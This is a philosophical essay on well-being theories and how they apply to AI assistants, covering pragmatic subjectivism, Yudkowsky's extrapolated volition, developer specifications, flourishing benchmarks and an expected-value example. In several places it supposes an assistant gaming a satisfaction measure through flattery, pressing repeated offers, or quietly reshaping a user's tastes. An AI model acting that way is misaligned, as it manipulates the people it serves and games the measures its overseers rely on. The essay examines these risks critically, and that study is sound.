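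Whether learning would benefit the contented person still affects whether we can justify forcing her to learn. If it would do her no good, nobody can justify forcing her by appealing to its intrinsic benefit to her. If it would do her some good, that counts in favour of the lessons, and we have to weigh it against her refusal. A contractualist, who judges policies by what everyone would agree to with suitable knowledge and motives, might expect broad agreement to a brief intervention when someone is suicidally depressed. It is much harder to imagine everyone agreeing to make happy people take geometry lessons.

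### Promoting what people see as good for them

Governments can't avoid the problem entirely, because they spend money to improve people's lives and need some idea of what would improve them. In *Well-Being Policy*, Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius (2015) propose that policy should promote what its beneficiaries themselves see as good for them, whichever theory of well-being is true. They call this view pragmatic subjectivism. It tells governments to promote people's "personal welfare values", which are more robust than preferences and concern how their own lives go, not everything they care about.

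Haybron and Tiberius give two main reasons why officials should not rely on their own theory of what is good for people. First, a policy that aims to benefit people should be justifiable from their own perspective. Second, nobody has direct access to what is good for others, so officials may well be wrong. Haybron and Tiberius accept that people can also be wrong about their own good, but think they tend not to be radically mistaken. An objectivist could agree with all of this. She might think that knowledge benefits the contented woman and still not want the government to act on that belief.

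In *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, Hersch argues that pragmatic subjectivism can't do without a theory of well-being. Haybron and Tiberius point out that the major theories agree about what matters most for most people, such as health and freedom from suffering, and that most people value these things. Hersch replies that if policy keeps to these areas, any of the theories would give the right results, so pragmatic subjectivism is useful only where the theories disagree, and there it faces two problems.

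One question is how to separate personal welfare values from a person's other values. A father may care deeply about his daughter's education, but without some idea of what his own good includes, it is hard to tell whether he values her education as part of that good or only for her sake. Haybron and Tiberius treat this as a practical question for another occasion. Hersch thinks it is too central to put off, since we can't tell whether personal welfare values are good evidence of well-being until we know which values they are.

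The other problem is that we can't say people are mostly right about their own good without a standard for telling when they are right. If the standard is that whatever they value is good for them, pragmatic subjectivism becomes ordinary subjectivism. If they can be wrong, as objectivists believe, we need to know how often. Hersch mentions people who mistakenly see avoiding medical treatment as part of their welfare.

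Haybron and Tiberius could rely more on their other reason, which is respect. We let people vote without first checking that they vote wisely, because they are entitled to a share in the decision. Similarly, a government might defer to people's values out of respect, even if those values were a rather poor guide to well-being. This seems a better defence of pragmatic subjectivism than the claim about reliability. But it turns the view into a principle about how governments should treat people, rather than a way of finding out what is good for them.

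Hersch's own proposal is a compromise between mental-state theories, desire theories and objective lists. He compares them to three sports fans who have to share a television. Amy likes basketball mainly because it has a ball, Ben likes tennis mainly because it avoids physical contact, and Casey likes relay races mainly because they are run in teams, so they can all watch volleyball. Hersch likewise takes one requirement from each theory and suggests that, for policy purposes, well-being consists of experiences that the person endorses and that are veridical, or true to what is actually happening.

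The contented person does well by this standard because she experiences her pleasure, endorses it, and isn't deceived about it. Physics wouldn't count if it bored her. An objectivist may feel that Ben has given up a lot by agreeing to volleyball, because the requirement taken from objectivist theories excludes illusions but doesn't give knowledge or achievement independent weight. Hersch claims only that the account could help people who disagree about well-being choose policies, not that it is true of well-being.

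Both proposals become harder to apply when a policy changes the attitudes it relies on. Suppose a city must choose between funding evening classes and funding the contented person's drug. Most residents value learning, so it funds the classes. In a neighbouring city, officials ignore the residents' values and fund the drug, and ten years later nearly everyone there is content and wants it to continue. A survey would now find support for the classes in the first city and for the drug in the second. The officials who ignored their residents plainly did wrong, but it is less obvious what their successors should do, especially for residents who were children when the drug arrived and have never wanted anything else.

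## Which kind of well-being a beneficent AI should promote

Developers who want an AI assistant to benefit people face much the same problem as those officials. Suppose the contented person has an assistant that plans her week, answers her questions and suggests things to do. If its developers want it to make her life better, they have to decide, at least roughly, what counts as better. They could train it to raise the satisfaction she reports, give her pleasure, serve the wishes she would have if she were informed, or provide the goods on a list. The choice is more delicate for them than for a city council, because an assistant that talks to her every day may also be able to change what she wants.

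### Four possible targets

Reported satisfaction is the easiest to measure. The developers could ask her to rate her life every month and train the assistant to raise the rating. This seems unlikely to alienate her, since the rating is her own. But the assistant could raise it by flattering her or lowering her expectations, without improving anything else. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) describes an extreme version of this failure, in which an AI trained to make humans smile ends up with a goal it can satisfy by filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

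If the developers choose pleasure, they will sometimes alienate people like the ascetic. The larger worry is about people who aren't yet content, because an assistant that aimed only at pleasure would have a reason to recommend engineered pleasure to nearly everyone. That includes the scientist who is repelled by the thought of a life without her work, and the procedure would also remove her objection to it. Yudkowsky mentions the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain and distress but disregard their liberty.

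An assistant that served informed wishes would try to work out what the contented person would want if she knew more. Her current ignorance would then not settle what the assistant promotes, but she may not identify with what her informed self would want. In practice, the assistant also supplies much of the information, which can affect what she ends up wanting. For example, she might love geometry if she started with puzzles but hate it if she started with definitions. There would then be no single answer to what she would want if informed until the assistant chose her first lesson.

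An assistant that promotes a list of objective goods clearly risks alienating people. With an unconstrained list, it would count a week of lessons as a benefit to a person who resented them. If the list had a resonance constraint, the lessons would benefit her only if they engaged her. The assistant could then look for a project that appeals to her, or change her until the lessons do. Most versions of the constraint treat the two results alike, and changing her might be quicker.

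In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explores a world where these choices are unavoidable. Machines there do everything useful better than people can, and people can reshape their own minds. Technology could remove the feeling of boredom directly, though Bostrom points out that a life might still *be* boring even if the person living it never feels bored. He treats pleasure as a large part of what could make such lives good, then asks what else they could contain. People might take their pleasure in beauty or understanding, do things for their own sake, and adopt artificial purposes to have something to strive for. Games already provide such purposes. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, so a machine that drops it in for her doesn't help.

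This suggests that an assistant does not always have to choose between pleasure and achievement, since it could look for projects the contented person would enjoy as much as her drug. She could acquire an artificial purpose in the ordinary way, by taking up golf because a friend plays and finding that she likes it. But if the assistant arranges for her to wake up wanting to play, her liking for golf is as much an installed attitude as her contentment.

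### Extrapolated volition and the informed self

Yudkowsky's proposal is closest to serving informed wishes, although he wasn't offering a theory of well-being. He wanted to specify a goal that designers could safely give to an AI far more capable than any person. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so handing him box A does what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for what Fred wants in the fuller sense, and an AI would have to extrapolate it from facts about Fred.

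Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to everyone together. Roughly, it is what humankind would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It counts only to the extent that the extrapolation is predictable and people's wishes agree. Yudkowsky meant it as a starting point for an AI, which could then replace it with whatever arrangement humanity turned out to want.

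Fred's mistake about the boxes is like Lonnie's mistake about the milk, and the informed self that Railton describes would correct both. But extrapolation can also include a person's wish to be morally better. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve. His supposed reason is that Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because Fred would repudiate it if he hated Steve less. That sounds right, but the reason concerns the kind of person Fred wants to be rather than his well-being. Korva, who would be worse off without meat, may similarly wish she were someone who gave it up. An AI that followed her volition might then help her give it up and leave her worse off.

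Yudkowsky also grades extrapolations by their *distance* from the actual person. A volition is at short distance if she would readily agree with it once it was explained, at medium distance if she would need extended education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect, and at long distance if she would find it incomprehensible. Railton has no such scale, since he gives the informed self all the information at once. For the uninformed woman, a love of geometry is probably at medium distance, because nobody could explain it to her in an afternoon.

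Yudkowsky thinks a human helper shouldn't extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are too unreliable at it and too inclined to meddle in each other's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". A helper who followed this advice could tell the uninformed woman about geometry but couldn't enrol her in a class and claim to be acting for her.

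He didn't apply this rule unchanged to machines. In his view, a genie that warned Fred about a dangerous wish and then granted it on Fred's orders wouldn't be helping him. But he proposed that, as distance grows, an AI's reasons to do something should weaken much faster than its reasons to prevent something. Suppose our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, though it may be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Similarly, an AI that suspects the contented person would come to love geometry has only a weak reason to push her towards it, and a stronger reason not to let anyone destroy her ability to enjoy it. Before finishing the paper, Yudkowsky moved these rules out of the initial design and treated them as ones that humanity might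 choose later.

Railton's informed self advises one person, whereas Yudkowsky pools everyone's volitions, partly because a six-month-old's own psychology may contain no wish to grow up. Extrapolating from the infant alone could therefore produce something very strange. The altered woman raises a similar problem. If an AI started from her present mind, it might find only a wish to stay content. If it also counted what other people want, it might restore her old interests, but she could reasonably ask what their wishes about her life have to do with *her* good. Yudkowsky accepts that a collective procedure could coerce individuals, though he guesses that its successor would include a bill of rights. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he recalls that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and tried to do things on his behalf.

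### What developers ask of their models

Current developers ask for something more modest. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have. The company uses the document in training and expects to revise it.

Anthropic asks Claude to attend to users' immediate desires, their deeper goals, their right to make decisions about their own lives, and their well-being. Well-being includes long-term flourishing, but Claude is supposed to care about it "without being paternalistic or dishonest". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns and should then try to fix it the user's way. Similarly, Claude could tell the contented person that she might enjoy learning something, and should then help with whatever she asked for.

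These instructions include more than one kind of well-being. Anthropic wants people to leave their conversations with Claude feeling better off, which is close to reported satisfaction. It also wants Claude to support people's growth and their connections with others, which sound like items on a list of objective goods. To avoid imposing Claude's own idea of the good, Anthropic tells it to draw on what humanity has learned about being a positive presence in someone's life. For example, people generally regard flattery and manipulation as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful. Like pragmatic subjectivism, this approach works best where people and theories mostly agree. It gives less guidance about someone who is happy and doesn't want to grow.

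Anthropic comes closest to the idea of an informed self when it discusses reliance. It wants Claude to avoid encouraging excessive reliance, but accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so giving her the code is fine, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve.

Whether someone would endorse an arrangement on reflection can depend on how much information the reflection includes. Suppose the uninformed woman lets Claude do all her thinking. After ten minutes of reflection, she may well endorse this, since thinking has never interested her, but she may not if her reflection includes what it would be like to understand a proof. The altered woman would probably endorse it either way. Reflective endorsement is a sensible test when someone asks for code, but it can't detect a loss that has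 also changed how the person reflects.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company wants its models to help users "make their own best decisions". The models should avoid steering users with an agenda, but should also try to understand users' goals, clarify assumptions and give critical feedback when appropriate.

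"Best" could mean best by the user's own standards or best for her. These are usually the same for someone choosing a mortgage, but they might differ for the contented person. A model that only helps her reason from her present goals will never suggest geometry, but if it asks whether those goals are the right ones, it begins to steer her, even if it does so politely.

### What the flourishing benchmarks measure

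Researchers have begun to score AI models on how well they support human flourishing. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a project directed by the company Gloo. Its seven dimensions are health, happiness, relationships, character, a sense of purpose, financial security and faith.

Five of these come from Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard, who chose them because nearly everyone wants them and people seek them for their own sake. He added financial stability as a support for the others. He regarded religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than one of its principal components. Hilliard and colleagues made faith a separate dimension, partly because surveys by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, found that people with an active church life tend to flourish more. This finding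 concerns the effects of faith, so it doesn't show that faith is good in itself for someone who has no interest in it. Hilliard and colleagues also point out that communion with God is central to flourishing for many religious people, which is a better reason to include faith when the user is one of them.

The benchmark contains 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters, such as those from medical and finance tests, have set answers. The others ask for advice, and a language model playing the part of an expert marks each reply against 25 yes-or-no questions. Hilliard and colleagues combine the results with geometric means, so that a high score on one dimension can't fully make up for a low score on another. They tested 28 models available by mid-2025. The best, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 out of 100 overall but only 43 for faith. No model reached the target of 90, which the researchers call somewhat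 arbitrary.

None of the marking scheme's 25 questions tests whether the user cares about a good or could come to care about it. A reply earns a point if it strongly encourages or persuades the user to act in line with the relevant dimension, and up to 12 points for referring to that dimension's principles and agreeing with most of them. It can also earn one point for acknowledging diverse values and circumstances.

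The alienation objection matters little for many of the benchmark's sample questions, because the people asking them already want the good that the dimension covers. One feels lost on a spiritual path, and another wants deeper relationships. We could learn more from a user who writes that her life is pleasant, that she doesn't want to learn anything, and that she wonders whether this is a problem. A reply that took her contentment seriously and mentioned a few things she might try would probably score lower than one that urged her to find a purpose.

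In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested longer exchanges. They drew 809 measures of behaviour from 26 benchmarks, including the Flourishing AI Benchmark, and grouped them into psychological, physical and social domains. One language model played a teenage or adult user for up to six turns, and another judged whether the tested model had shown a particular helpful or harmful behaviour. Across 48,540 conversations, the ten tested models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. Human experts reviewed a sample, and the majority agreed with the automated judge 83.3% of the time.

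The models did worst at supporting learning, where they showed the helpful behaviour in 45.9% of tests and avoided the harmful one in only 16.3%. For agency and purpose, the figures were 56.0% and 43.9%. The researchers instructed the simulated user to try to provoke failures, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail ordinary users. Reviewers judged the pressure significant or extreme in about 71% of the conversations they rated.

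In one example, a learner is choosing between a design course and a programming course and presses the model to decide for her. The model passes if it invites her to weigh the options by her own interests and priorities, but not if it only compares the courses for her. This criterion protects her from having a machine arrange her life, but it also treats thinking for herself as something she should do whether or not she wants to. An adult who has thought about both courses, likes them equally and would be happy for someone else to pick might find the invitation tiresome. By Anthropic's standard, relying on the model here could be acceptable.

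Both benchmarks score what models write, so neither can show whether a good engaged a real person. *Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly objects that existing evaluations are largely confined to single questions and answers, although the ultimate target is the user's state of being. ImpactBench goes beyond single answers, but a simulated user can't discover three weeks later that she loves design. To test engagement, researchers would have to follow people who took a suggestion and ask whether they enjoyed the result and what they enjoyed about it.

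### An invented example

An assistant has to give advice before philosophers agree about well-being, so its developers might have it weigh several theories by how likely each is to be true. In an invented example, leaving the contented person alone gives her 10 units of pleasure, while imposing an achievement on her gives her 6 units of pleasure and 8 units of achievement that doesn't engage her.

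Under hedonism, imposing scores 6, because only the pleasure counts. It also scores 6 under a list with the resonance constraint, because the achievement doesn't resonate with her and so doesn't count. Under an unconstrained list, it scores 14. If *u* is the assistant's credence in the unconstrained list, the expected score of imposing is 6 + 8*u*, which exceeds 10 only if *u* is more than one half.

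The assistant could also offer her a project. Suppose she has a 0.25 probability of accepting, which would give her 8 units of pleasure and 8 of achievement that engages her. If she declines, she keeps her 10 units of pleasure. The offer's expected value is 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 10 = 9.5 under hedonism and 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 10 = 11.5 under both lists. The last column of the table uses credences of 0.4 in hedonism, 0.3 in the constrained list and 0.3 in the unconstrained list.

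| Option | Hedonism | List with the resonance constraint | Unconstrained list | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Impose achievement | 6 | 6 | 14 | 8.4 |
| Offer a project | 9.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 10.7 |

Offering does best here. If *h* is the credence in hedonism and *q* is the probability that she accepts, the expected score of offering is 10 + *q*(6 − 8*h*). So if there is any chance she accepts, offering is better than leaving her alone whenever *h* is below three-quarters.

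This result depends on the assumption that declining the offer leaves her no worse off. Suppose instead that the offer makes her wonder whether she is wasting her life, and that if she declines she is left with 9 units of pleasure. The expected score of offering then falls to 9.95, slightly below the score for leaving her alone. An assistant that cares about her well-being therefore has to consider how it makes the offer. "There's a beginners' astronomy evening on Thursday" is less likely to unsettle her than a remark about her unused potential.

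The example also assumes that a unit of achievement on a list is worth as much as a unit of pleasure under hedonism, which nobody knows how to establish. If a unit of achievement were worth twice as much as a unit of pleasure, imposing would be better than leaving her alone once the credence in the unconstrained list exceeded one quarter. If it were worth half as much, imposing could at best do as well as leaving her alone.

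Finally, the scores leave out the wrong of imposing anything on her. Including that wrong would strengthen the case against imposing, and some people would say it rules out imposition regardless of the scores. They could still use the scores to compare offering with leaving her alone.

### When the adviser is an AI

A friend could do this arithmetic too, but an AI adviser may reach far more people. If it made the same offer to a million contented people, about 250,000 would accept, and each of those would lose 2 units of pleasure if hedonism is true. The expected score per person is the same as before, but the mistakes would all go in the same direction. Human friends give conflicting advice, so some people take up projects while others don't, and everyone can see how both groups get on. If one model nudged everyone towards projects, there would be fewer people without projects to compare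 with.

An AI adviser may also be more persuasive, if only because it doesn't get tired or embarrassed. Suppose the assistant repeated the offer every day, with an independent 0.25 chance of success each time. After ten days, there would be about a 94% chance that she had accepted. Real people would probably get annoyed long before then, but the calculation shows how easily an offer can turn into pressure. The assistant also has a reason to press, because the offer's expected score would rise from 10.7 to 12.8 if it could make acceptance certain, and nothing in the example penalises it for changing her tastes to do so.

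Here the resonance constraint protects the contented person less than we might expect. It prevents the assistant from counting an achievement she resents as a benefit, but the assistant can satisfy it by making her like the achievement. So developers who adopt the constraint also need to limit how an assistant may bring people to care about things. Rosati's second condition could provide such a limit, since the contented person, thinking calmly, may not care what she would want after months of expert persuasion.

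*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for well-being, proposes tests for some of these effects. Evaluators would check whether repeated conversations increase regret, entrench a belief or deepen a person's reliance on the assistant. The paper also recommends following up with willing users days or weeks later, and using established life-satisfaction questionnaires in studies. Developers could also use the follow-ups in training where they prove valid.

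These tests would be a clear improvement on asking people how they feel at the end of a conversation. They would identify someone who let an assistant choose her career and now wishes she hadn't. But they would miss a change that also removed her regret, because she would then report high satisfaction and no regrets on every questionnaire. Developers who trained an assistant on those answers would reward it for changing her as much as for helping her.

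Researchers could partly correct for this by also asking people beforehand which changes they would welcome. A man might say he would be glad to become more patient but wouldn't want to lose interest in his children, even if he ended up happier. If he later reports that he is happy and rarely thinks about his children, his earlier answer is a reason for concern. But an earlier refusal shouldn't be enough to rule out a change. Ben, the schoolboy who loves computer games, would have refused most of what he later came to value. When the two answers conflict, it helps to know whether the person changed his mind because of something he learned about the options, and whether he could still change it back.

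Some mistakes are also much easier to undo than others. If the assistant is wrong to recommend geometry, she can give it up in the second week. If it is wrong to recommend the procedure that removed the altered woman's interests, she won't want the mistake corrected. A prediction that she will be happy afterwards is therefore little reassurance. Before she decides, the assistant could suggest a version of the drug that wears off, or ask her to name a date when she would like to stop and reconsider. Caution doesn't always favour leaving people as they are, because someone who puts off making friends for forty years can't get those years back.

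A critic might say that even gentle offers steer people. An assistant has to choose which projects to mention, when, and in what order. If it mentions none, it leaves the contented person to her drug, which also affects how her life goes. On this view, OpenAI can't keep its models from steering people and can only choose the direction. An article in Lawfare makes a similar point about values, describing the constitution's emphasis on autonomy and individual well-being as characteristic of Western, educated, rich and democratic societies. Someone who thinks her family should help decide how she lives might not consider an assistant neutral if it keeps asking what *she* wants.

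The critic is right that no way of making offers is neutral in its effects. Even a random choice of projects wouldn't be, since someone has to decide what goes into the draw. But a person is in a much better position if she has some control over how an assistant steers her, because she can find out why it suggested something, ask for different suggestions, or tell it to stop and have it obey. An assistant that quietly reorders her reading until she develops an interest in geometry gives her no such control, even if she ends up grateful.

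The assistant could also ask her what kinds of suggestions she wants and how often. The uninformed woman would probably ask for none, and might never discover that she loves geometry. If geometry would have been good for her, respecting her answer could leave her worse off. The assistant could make this less likely by asking again once a year, which would still steer her a little, though she could answer with a single word.
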